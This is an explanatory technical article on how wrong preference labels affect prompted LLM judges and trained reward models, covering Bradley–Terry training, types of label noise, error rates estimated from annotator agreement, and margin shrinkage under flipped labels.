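# How label errors affect prompted judges and trained reward models

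## What are a prompted judge, a trained reward model and a label error?

AI systems produce more outputs than people can check by hand, so developers often use a second model, called an automatic evaluator, to score them. For example, a customer might ask a software company's support chatbot, "You charged me twice this month. How do I get the second payment back?" Answer A gives the steps for getting a refund, which are to open the Billing page, select the duplicate charge and press "Request refund". Answer B is three times as long. It includes an apology, thanks for the customer's loyalty and an explanation of billing cycles, but it leaves out how to get the money back. Answer A is better, so a good evaluator should rank it first.

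The company can build such an evaluator in two ways. It can make a prompted judge by putting instructions and a few labelled examples in the prompt of an existing language model, without changing the model's weights. Or it can make a trained reward model by collecting thousands of human preferences and adjusting a model's weights until its scores fit them. In both cases, people usually supply the labels and get some of them wrong.

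### How a prompted judge reaches a verdict

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field, write a judge as a function R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), which takes one or more candidate answers and returns a result. With one candidate the judgment is pointwise, for instance a score or an accept/reject decision. With two it is pairwise, as in the support task. A pairwise prompt with four labelled examples could look like this:

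```
Decide which of two support answers better serves the customer.
Reply with "A" or "B".

Example 1
Question: How do I reset my password?
Answer A: Press "Forgot password" on the login page.
Answer B: Passwords are an important part of security.
Better answer: A

Example 2
Question: Can I use the app offline?
Answer A: We are always working on new features.
Answer B: Yes, for files you have already downloaded.
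Better answer: B

Example 3
Question: Where are my invoices?
Answer A: We send our customers many kinds of document.
Answer B: Under Account, then Invoices.
Better answer: B

Example 4
Question: How do I cancel my plan?
Answer A: Under Account, press "Cancel plan".
Answer B: We would be so sorry to see you go!
Better answer: A

Item to judge
Question: You charged me twice this month. How do I get
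the second payment back?
Answer A: [the refund steps]
Answer B: [the long apology]
Better answer:
```

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After the last line of this prompt, the company's software can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" and choose the more likely one. If "A" has a probability of 0.81 and "B" has 0.17, the verdict is A. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) read verdicts this way from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the token "Yes" for accept and "No" for reject.

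Other judges write some text first. The evaluation prompt in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls for a one-sentence comparison and then, on a new line, the letter alone, which software can pick out.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that most of the judges it tested favoured whichever answer came first. It also describes a bias towards long answers. To counter the order bias, *Codifying the Judge* (2026) randomises which response appears as A.

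The four examples shift the model's next-token probabilities without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. If the company deletes the examples, it has a zero-shot judge, which can still give a verdict from the instructions and what the model has already learned.

### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model takes a prompt x and a single response y and returns a number, r(x, y). Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and attach an output that produces this number. To train the reward model, they show annotators many pairs of responses and record which response the annotators choose in each pair.

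The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If Answer A scores 1.5 and Answer B scores 0.5, the margin between them is 1 and the formula predicts that 73% of choices go to A. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this formula to learn rewards for Atari games and simulated robots from people's comparisons of one- to two-second video clips. Reward models for language models use the same formula.

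Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

For the support pair, with A as the chosen answer and a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 3 it would be 0.05, and with a margin of −1, where B scores above A, it would be 1.31. Each training step therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The label alone determines which answer is chosen, so a wrong label raises the worse answer's score relative to the better one's.

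The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The size of a difference doesn't matter either if the scores are only used to pick the better answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order.

### Where the labels enter

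A prompted judge starts with a standard of quality, because the model has already learned something about what a helpful answer looks like. The examples in its prompt adjust that standard each time it gives a verdict. A reward model also starts with knowledge of language, but its new output has no standard of quality until it is trained on preference labels. It uses those labels only during training.

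A reward model averages over its labels across similar answers, because the same weights score all of them. If annotators prefer a vague apology to clear refund steps in one pair but prefer the refund steps in nine similar pairs, the nine labels outweigh the one. Annotators typically compare each response only once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public chatbot rankings, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model on average.

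Suppose that annotators get 10% of labels wrong, independently of one another. A judge prompt with four randomly drawn examples then has a 66% chance of containing no wrong label, a 29% chance of containing one and a 5% chance of containing two or more. A reward model's training set of 10,000 pairs contains about 1,000 wrong labels, with a standard deviation of 30. Most judge prompts therefore have a lower error rate than the pool they are drawn from, but when a prompt does contain a wrong label, that label makes up a quarter of its examples and is present for every verdict. Experiments are needed to tell whether the judge's prior standard outweighs that error.

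Some evaluators combine the two designs. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained judges that write out their reasoning before scoring two answers. The training reward was 2 points when the scores matched the labelled order and −1.5 when they did not. Because labels change the weights of such a judge, label errors affect it through training, as they do a reward model.

### Symmetric, one-sided and instance-dependent errors

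The error rate, η, is the share of labels that differ from those a correct annotator would give. It doesn't measure how the errors are distributed, so two datasets with the same η can mislead an evaluator to very different degrees.

Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability, whichever answer is correct. For example, an annotator might misclick one time in twenty, regardless of how long the answers are or how hard the pair is to judge. Experimenters usually create symmetric noise by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs.

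Label noise is one-sided when most of the errors go in the same direction. An annotator who mistakes length for effort picks Answer B in the support pair and makes the same error whenever the better answer is shorter, but rarely errs in the other direction. *CleanRM* (2026) describes this pattern for answers rated one at a time, using μ(x) for the probability that a good answer gets a bad label and ν(x) for the probability that a bad answer gets a good one. An annotator who approves every courteous reply has a high ν and a μ near zero.

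Nishimori and colleagues prove that one-sided errors in pairwise labels give a reward model the same expected loss as symmetric noise at the average error rate, provided the errors depend only on the position of the better answer. This follows because swapping the two answers also swaps the label. In their example, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs. The labels are always right for those pairs and wrong for half of the others, so the equivalent symmetric rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

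Length, by contrast, stays with an answer when the order changes, so a reward model can learn it as if it were quality. Nishimori and colleagues give an example of one-sided noise in which an annotator always favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's. A reward model can learn this preference too, because GPT-4's style also stays with its answers.

Instance-dependent noise varies with the item. If Answer B did contain the refund steps, but only in its last line, the two answers would be close in quality and more annotators would choose the wrong one. Sun and colleagues likewise assume that the probability of a correct label rises from chance (0.5) towards 1 as the true difference in quality grows. The categories overlap. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, defines noise as instance-dependent whenever its probability depends on the features of the data, and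 by that definition a preference for long answers is both instance-dependent and one-sided.

### Mistakes, disagreement and chance

An unexpected label may be an error or a reasoned disagreement. One annotator may choose Answer B because they misread it. Another may choose it because the customer sounded upset and they think an apology matters more than speed. More careful annotation would not remove that disagreement.

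*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure for separating label errors from valid disagreement. It used 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed about whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled the items and wrote 1,933 explanations, one for each label they gave. At least a month later, they judged every explanation, including their own, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error only if no annotator who had given it still stood by their explanation. The annotators reaffirmed 89% of their own explanations, and many items kept more than one valid label. A study that treats all disagreement as error will therefore overstate η.

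The Bradley–Terry model treats each choice as a random draw, so an annotator who follows it perfectly will sometimes pick the lower-scored answer without making a mistake or holding different values. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled labels for 300,000 pairs from this model and added no mistakes, yet 33.6% of the labels favored the lower-scored answer.

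*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, separates random variation in choices from mistakes. Its program can first draw a choice from the Bradley–Terry model and then flip it with a fixed probability ε. If the better answer's true score is higher by Δ, the simulated annotator labels it as preferred with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function. The table gives this probability for ε = 5%.

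| True difference in score (Δ) | Labels for the worse answer, chance alone | Labels for the worse answer, chance plus 5% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (very close) | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 5 (very clear) | 0.7% | 5.6% |

The mistakes are hard to distinguish from chance variation on close pairs, but they account for nearly all the wrong labels on clear pairs, where the model predicts almost none. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random, however obvious the comparison.

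With two possible labels, a random replacement matches the original half the time, so replacing a share c of the labels at random has the same effect as flipping c/2 of them. The 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed therefore amounts to an error rate of 5%, and a model that tolerates 40% replacement has tolerated only 20% flips. Replacing every label has the same effect as flipping half, which leaves no information in the labels. Papers use both conventions. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swap the chosen and rejected responses, and they point out that studies of image classifiers usually substitute random labels.

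### What counts as graceful degradation

In engineering, a system degrades gracefully when its performance falls slowly and predictably as conditions worsen. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the phrase to reward models trained on partly randomised labels. Comparing a judge with a reward model requires defining the phrase in terms of things an experimenter can measure.

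One measure of graceful degradation is the average loss of clean accuracy, which is agreement with correct labels on uncorrupted test items. An evaluator that falls from 80% to 77% as the label error rate η rises from 0 to 20% has lost 3 percentage points. The shape of the decline also matters, since accuracy that holds steady and then collapses has not degraded gracefully.

The variation between runs also matters, and an experimenter measures it by repeating the test with new draws of examples or training labels. An evaluator that loses 3 points on average may lose none in most runs and 20 in a few, so a company that builds only one judge may get one of the bad runs. Results can vary widely even without deliberate errors. When Ahmad and colleagues put a single labelled example in the prompt and drew it five times, the share of answers that their judge accepted on one video question-answering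 test ranged from 53% to 71%. The model that wrote the answers also received the examples, so the judge alone may not account for the whole range.

Finally, ordinary tests can miss the loss. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped 10% of the labels in a reward model's training data and found that accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, although the margins between chosen and rejected answers had begun to shrink. Errors in the test labels can also hide a loss. If the annotators who favour long answers also label the company's test set, a reward model that has learned the same preference will score well on it, and the company will see no problem until customers start receiving Answer B.

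## How often are preference labels wrong, and on which comparisons?

No large preference dataset comes with a list of correct labels, so researchers estimate its error rate indirectly, usually by giving the same pair of answers to two people and counting how often they choose the same one. Most published agreement rates lie between 60% and 80%. If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, the share of wrong labels is probably nearer 16% than 27%, though it may be higher or lower depending on why they disagreed.

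### How often annotators agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts. They agreed with one another on 72% of the training pairs and with the researchers on about 73%. On one subset they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Shen and colleagues cite 76% for this project, which is close to the subset figure but too high for the training data.

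*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences. The labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

The lowest well-known agreement rate is for HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' labels only about 63% of the time. They had selected the workers for writing quality, without checking their labels. The researchers suspected that the roughly 320 pairs in this check were a poor sample, because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

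Better-qualified annotators don't necessarily agree more. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, hired 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students labelled the data, and the researchers removed the 15% of samples on which the students could not reach a consensus. This filtering makes the remaining labels cleaner but also excludes many of the hard comparisons.

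### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose that every pair has one correct label and that two annotators each get it wrong with probability η, independently of each other. They agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − η)², or if both are wrong, which has probability η². Therefore

agreement = (1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η(1 − η).

Solving for η gives η = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2, where a is the agreement rate. If a is 0.73, η is 16%. The annotators disagree more often than either of them errs, because they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

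| Who was compared | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, second group of labellers | 77.3% | 13.1% |
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 72.6% | 16.4% |
| Reddit summaries, labellers | 72% | 16.8% |
| Research reports, experts | 71.4% | 17.3% |
| HH-RLHF, researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 24.5% |

The last row assumes that researchers and crowdworkers err equally often. Given their 63% agreement, a lower error rate for researchers would imply a higher one for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers would get 31% of labels wrong if researchers got 16% wrong, and 37% if researchers made no errors. Wu infers noise of only 10–15% from the same 63%, but two annotators with error rates in that range would agree 75–82% of the time.

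The same conversion applies to a range that papers often cite. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the share of noisy preferences at 20–40%. They collected these figures from earlier work and counted disagreement with a reference label as noise. If the reference labels were as unreliable as the labels being tested, disagreement of 20–40% would mean error rates of about 11–28%.

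### When the conversion fails

The formula underestimates the error rate when annotators make mistakes on the same pairs. This can happen without any shared bias, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose annotators mislabel half the pairs 5% of the time and the other half 35% of the time. Their true error rate is 20%, but they agree 72.5% of the time, so the formula gives 16.5%.

When annotators share a bias, they can agree on the wrong label, so their agreement hides more errors. Two annotators who mistake length for effort will both wrongly prefer the long apology in the support example. If the correlation between two annotators' errors is 0.3, an agreement of 73% implies an error rate of 26%, compared with 16% if their errors are independent.

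In the summarisation project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent errors at a constant rate would have raised it to about 78%, and the mixture of easy and hard pairs above would have raised it to about 75%. The observed figure lies between the two, so it doesn't show how independent the errors are.

If a question has no single right answer, the formula overestimates the error rate because it counts differences of opinion as mistakes. Annotators who never made a mistake would agree only 73% of the time if 54% of the pairs were matters of taste on which they split evenly. *Helpful or Safe?* raises this problem for UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses. The original ratings cover four qualities, including helpfulness and honesty, but a widely used version reduces them to one verdict per prompt. When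 the more helpful response is also the less safe one, that verdict depends on which quality matters more.

Asking narrower questions removes some of this disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

Discussion can also help separate mistakes from differences of opinion. The summarisation researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, so many of their disagreements were probably oversights that a colleague could point out, although some people may have given way to avoid an argument.

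### Why a flagged label need not be wrong

Label noise can also be estimated without a second annotator. Cleanlab, an open-source library, flags labels that contradict a classifier's predictions. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran it on five public datasets and used the share of labels it flagged as an estimate of the noise.

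| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP (Reddit responses) | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The 47.77% figure for SHP is implausible as a rate of random error. If that share of its labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would match only about 52% of the labels in a test set. Gao and colleagues list a reward model that disagreed with 26.3% of SHP's labels, so it matched about 74%. With that many wrong labels, a 74% match would be possible only if many of the errors followed a pattern the model could learn.

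A likelier explanation is that Pan and colleagues tested responses one at a time, since their count of 321,600 samples is exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. A "chosen" response is only better than the one it was paired with. If a customer receives two useless answers, the less useless one is still labelled "chosen", and a classifier that reads it alone may reasonably predict that it was rejected. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a classifier was 5–15 points less accurate when it labelled single responses than when it compared two.

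A low share of flagged labels doesn't prove that the labels are right either, because a classifier that has learned the annotators' bias towards long answers won't flag the mistakes that bias causes.

### Do annotators stand by their choices?

Wu tested whether people notice when a label doesn't match their choice. Fifty participants each chose the better of two AI responses in 20 pairs. For four of those pairs, Wu then presented the rejected response as the participant's choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 people missed all four. In 21% of cases, the explanation drew on the rejected response. One participant praised its clear list of steps, although the response they had chosen contained no list. In another 34.5%, the explanation fitted the original choice, so participants still remembered something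 about it.

The 91% is not an error rate, because Wu swapped the responses after participants had chosen and didn't test whether their choices were correct. Ordinary annotation tools don't swap answers, and the explanation page showed only one response, so participants had nothing to compare it with. But the experiment does show that people often don't object when a preference they have just expressed is reversed. A company therefore shouldn't expect annotators to catch many misclicks when it asks them to explain their choices.

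Asking people the same question twice tests stability more directly. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses to their own queries and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If each person had a fixed preference and reported it with independent errors, 68% agreement would imply an error rate of 20%. But the sample is small, with a 95% interval for agreement of roughly 57–77%. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to or from a tie rather than reversals.

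### Errors gather on close comparisons

In that experiment, people who had first called a response "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who had called it "slightly better". The formula gives error rates of 15% and 29%, respectively.

The summarisation researchers found a similar gap. They agreed with each other about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model and the other from a person, but only about 65% of the time when both came from the same model. These agreement rates imply error rates of 11% and 23%, respectively.

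Close comparisons may also help explain the low agreement on HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues measured the similarity of the two responses in each pair and found many more near-duplicates in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. Hesitation alone can't account for the low agreement, because Anthropic had already left out every comparison where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. The experts who compared research reports also had a hard task, because Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question. After correction for chance, the experts agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

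As AI models improve, more comparisons will be between two good answers. Anthropic's reward model became less accurate when both responses had high scores, partly because such scores tend to be close together. The same annotators may therefore make more errors on a newer model's outputs than on an older one's.

### How language models' labels go wrong

Developers often use language models to write preference labels because they are cheaper than people. Different models can give very consistent labels. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used preference pairs built from the annotations of four language-model judges, and changing the judge reversed the preferred answer in only 1.2% of pairs. But judges with the same bias would also agree, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy.

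*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared users' preferences with those of language-model judges and pretrained reward models. Each pair contained one response that drew on the user's personal information and one that did not. Users had no clear preference for the personalised responses, but the judges and reward models chose them substantially more often. A zero-shot judge matched only 59.6% of the users' clear preferences. Collecting more labels from the same judge would not correct this bias, because its errors mostly favour the personalised response.

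Lv and colleagues report a similar figure for expert preferences. GPT-5 matched the experts' majority verdict on 59.9% of these difficult pairs. If each expert errs independently on 17.3% of pairs, a majority of three would be wrong on about 8%, and GPT-5 would be wrong on about 38%.

When a model and a person disagree, the person may be wrong. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers and a language model rated the same chatbot responses. When the researchers inspected the disagreements, they tended to side with the model. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), which allowed ties as a third answer, a language model agreed with trained annotators on 64% of 209 items but with members of the public on only 44%.

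Language models also tend to confuse particular answers with each other. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested a classifier that chooses among several options for a message. A second language model disagreed with the original labels on 37 of 1,065 test items, or 3.5%. In 18 of the 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it picked the option most easily confused with the original label. Random picks would have done so about nine times. The researchers estimated that 3.5% symmetric noise in the training labels would lower the classifier's accuracy by 0.1 points, while the same amount of confusion between similar options would lower it by 1.3 points.

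Some errors come from the software around the model. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted UltraFeedback's responses by overall score and found that some of the highest-scoring responses had very negative written critiques. According to Wu, correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, and the software bug had gone unnoticed for months. Some of those changes may not correct clear errors, since a small change in ratings can reverse a close comparison. A developer who had only checked how well GPT-4 judges answers would have missed the bug.

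### Low, middle and high error rates

Error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% cover most of the realistic range. A rate of 10% is reasonable for a majority vote among three experts (about 8% if their errors are independent) or for single labels on easy comparisons (about 11%). A rate of 20% suits datasets where one trained annotator labels each pair. Such annotators agree 72–73% of the time, which implies an error rate of 16–17%, or higher if they tend to get the same hard pairs wrong. A rate of 30% is more realistic for crowdworkers or for comparisons between similar answers, and is close to the 31% estimated for HH-RLHF and the 29% for "slightly better" preferences.

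Researchers use similar error rates in experiments. For example, *PLC-DPO* (2026) tests swap rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5–20% as a rule of thumb for most annotation. That range is too low for HH-RLHF if the estimates above are right.

The swap rate in an experiment is usually lower than the total error rate, because the original labels contain errors. If a share η₀ of the original labels is wrong and a researcher swaps a random share s, the total error rate is η₀ + s − 2η₀s. The last term appears because some swaps correct an existing error. If 16% of the original labels are wrong, swapping 20% at random produces a total error rate of about 30%.

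## What do wrong labels do to a trained reward model?

Random label errors usually make a reward model less confident before they change which answers it scores higher. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random and there are plenty of labels, the scores of good and bad answers move closer together, but the better answer usually still scores higher. Wrong labels do more harm when data are scarce, because the model can memorise them. They also do more harm when they follow a pattern that the model can learn in place of quality, such as a preference for long answers.

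### Why random flips shrink margins

Suppose that annotators who made no mistakes would choose Answer A over Answer B with probability p, and that random mistakes then reverse a share η of all labels, as in the B-Pref simulation. A label favours A if the annotator preferred A and made no mistake, or preferred B and made one. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)p + η.

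The reward model learns from the recorded labels, so with unlimited data its predicted probability approaches q instead of p. If p is 0.9 and η is 0.2, q is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, and a probability of 0.74 to a margin of ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. The errors roughly halve the margin, but A still scores higher.

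The better answer stays ahead at any error rate below one half. Subtracting ½ from both sides of the formula gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½).

When η is below ½, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so q lies on the same side of ½ as p and the margin keeps its sign. At η = ½ the margin is zero, and above ½ its sign reverses. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate the share of flipped labels in a dataset, and notes that the estimate works only when that share is below ½. This is because a 30% flip rate with the correct scores produces the same labels as a 70% flip rate with every score reversed.

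Flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones, as the table shows.

| True margin | Margin with 10% flipped | With 20% flipped | With 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| Upper limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

The upper limit exists because a fixed share of labels favours the worse answer, however bad it is. During training, a correct label raises the margin m with a strength of 1 − σ(m), and a wrong label lowers it with a strength of σ(m). At a 20% error rate, a very clear pair has four correct labels for every wrong one. When the margin reaches 1.39, each correct label has a strength of 0.2 and each wrong one 0.8, so four correct labels cancel one wrong label and the margin stops growing.

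### When shrunken margins change the ranking

The calculation above treats each pair separately, but a reward model gives each answer a single score, so its margins have to add up. If A scores 2 above B and B scores 2 above C, A must score 4 above C. With 20% of labels flipped, the labels imply margins of 0.99 between A and B and 0.99 between B and C, which add up to 1.97, but a margin of only 1.32 between A and C. No three scores can fit all three margins. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit has margins of 0.79, 0.79 and 1.58.

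This compromise keeps the answers in the right order. The order also stays right whenever every pair of answers is compared equally often, because the fitted scores then follow the share of comparisons that each answer wins. Symmetric flips move these shares towards one half without changing their order.

Wrong labels can change the order in which a reward model ranks answers if annotators rarely compare some of them directly. Suppose a company's support answers fall into four types, and annotators make only three kinds of comparison: answers with a link against apologies, full steps against partial steps, and partial steps against apologies.

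| Type of answer | True score | Fitted score with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Full refund steps with a link | 4.5 | 1.35 |
| Full refund steps | 4 | 1.97 |
| Partial steps | 2 | 0.99 |
| Apology without steps | 0 | 0 |

The model would recover the true scores if no labels were flipped. Flipped labels make it rank answers with a link below those without one, because they shrink one large score gap more than two smaller gaps that add up to nearly the same distance. A real reward model would probably score the two best types of answer more alike, because they share most of their content. This example is a calculation rather than an experiment, so it shows that flipped labels can distort a ranking but not how often they do.

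Chance variation in annotators' choices doesn't distort scores in this way if it follows the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators become half as sensitive to quality, every margin halves, so margins that added up before still add up. In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, chance made a third of the labels favour the lower-scored answer, but the benefit of more data followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, with a slightly looser fit. Flipping 20% of labels can therefore distort a ranking that would stay the same if chance made a larger share of labels favour the lower-scored answer.

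### Why models learn the pattern first and the errors later

Smaller margins are harder to learn from a limited number of labels. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove that reward models need less data when few preference probabilities are close to one half. They bound the average quality lost by choosing the answer with the highest learned score instead of the best answer. Apart from constants, the bound is the squared error of the learned scores raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). The value of α is 0 when there is no guarantee that preferences are clear, and approaches 1 when nearly all are. With a squared error of 0.001, the bound is 0.1 at α = 0 and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1. Flipped labels bring every preference probability closer to one half, so the same number of labels gives a less reliable ranking.

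With limited data, a model can also memorise individual wrong labels. Suppose 100 similar pairs have 80 correct labels and 20 wrong ones. At the start of training, the margins are near zero and every label has the same strength, 0.5. The 80 correct labels outweigh the 20 wrong ones, so the model learns what the better answers have in common.

When the margin reaches 3, each correct label has a strength of only 0.05 and each wrong label has 0.95, so the 20 wrong labels together have about five times the effect of the 80 correct ones. If the model can't distinguish the wrongly labeled pairs from the others, the margin falls back to 1.39. A large model can often distinguish them by some incidental detail, such as an unusual product name. It can then learn the wrong verdict on these 20 pairs while keeping a high margin on the other 80, and it may repeat the mistake on new answers that mention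 the same product.

*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed that standard image-recognition networks could fit a training set perfectly even when every label was random. A network with that much capacity can memorise any wrong label. *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) showed that networks could still learn from very noisy data. For every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, the researchers added 100 randomly labelled ones, and the network still recognised more than 90% of new digits. Images of a digit had the correct label about 11 times for every 10 times they had any particular wrong label, and with enough images that small advantage was enough.

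Later work found the same sequence in language models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2022 study of BERT, an early language model, that divided training on noisy labels into fitting, settling and memorisation. The paper also cites evidence that models memorise fewer wrong labels when training adjusts only a small set of added weights.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* measured the accuracy of three language models trained to classify reviews as positive or negative with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-2's accuracy fell from 91.3% with clean labels to 90.7%, 88.8% and then 75.5%. Qwen2, with 0.5 billion parameters, fell from 94.4% to 90.7%, 81.6% and 57.7%. Llama-2, with 7 billion, went from 94.1% to 91.6%, 95.1% and 85.1%. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with clean labels, so differences of a few points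 may reflect variation between runs. All three models lost much more accuracy between 30% and 40% than between 0% and 20%, and GPT-2 and Qwen2 became unreliable well before the theoretical limit of 50%. Typing errors in the reviews had almost no effect at any of these rates.

Memorisation also makes a dataset look cleaner than it is. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* estimates the flip rate on comparisons held out from training, because estimates from the training comparisons were too low. One would expect this if the model had already fitted some of the wrong labels.

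### How accuracy hides the damage

In an early experiment, Shen and colleagues trained reward models from four language models on four public preference datasets, flipping a growing share of the training labels. They concluded that performance was largely unaffected until 30–40% of labels were flipped. The table gives each model's accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a percentage of its peak accuracy on the same dataset.

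| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama-2-chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because random guessing is right half the time. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing achieves 71% of that peak. Keeping 78.9% of the peak would mean an accuracy of 55%, a loss of about three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. Keeping 95.4% would mean an accuracy of 67%, a loss of about one-sixth.

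The ordinary Llama-2 model had the two worst results, so a larger model isn't necessarily more robust. Its chat version did much better on HH-RLHF, but Meta had already trained it on part of that dataset, so it may have learned some of the correct preferences before Shen and colleagues flipped any labels.

The models also became less confident, as the margin formula predicts. As more labels were flipped, the probabilities they gave to the better answers moved towards 0.5. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of labels were flipped. By that measure the model improved, because the model trained on clean labels had been overconfident. A company that checked only this gap could therefore miss the damage from wrong labels.

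Wu measured margins and accuracy together. He trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. He started from DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion), and repeated each run with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma-2. He trained each model on the data only once, which limited its opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

The average margin halved at a swap rate of about 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2. The formula predicts halving at about 10% for a clean margin of 4, 19% for a margin of 2.20 and 25% for margins near zero. DeBERTa's result lies within that range, but Gemma-2's margins shrank more slowly than the formula predicts for any fully fitted model. A single pass through the data may not have been enough for them to reach the predicted values.

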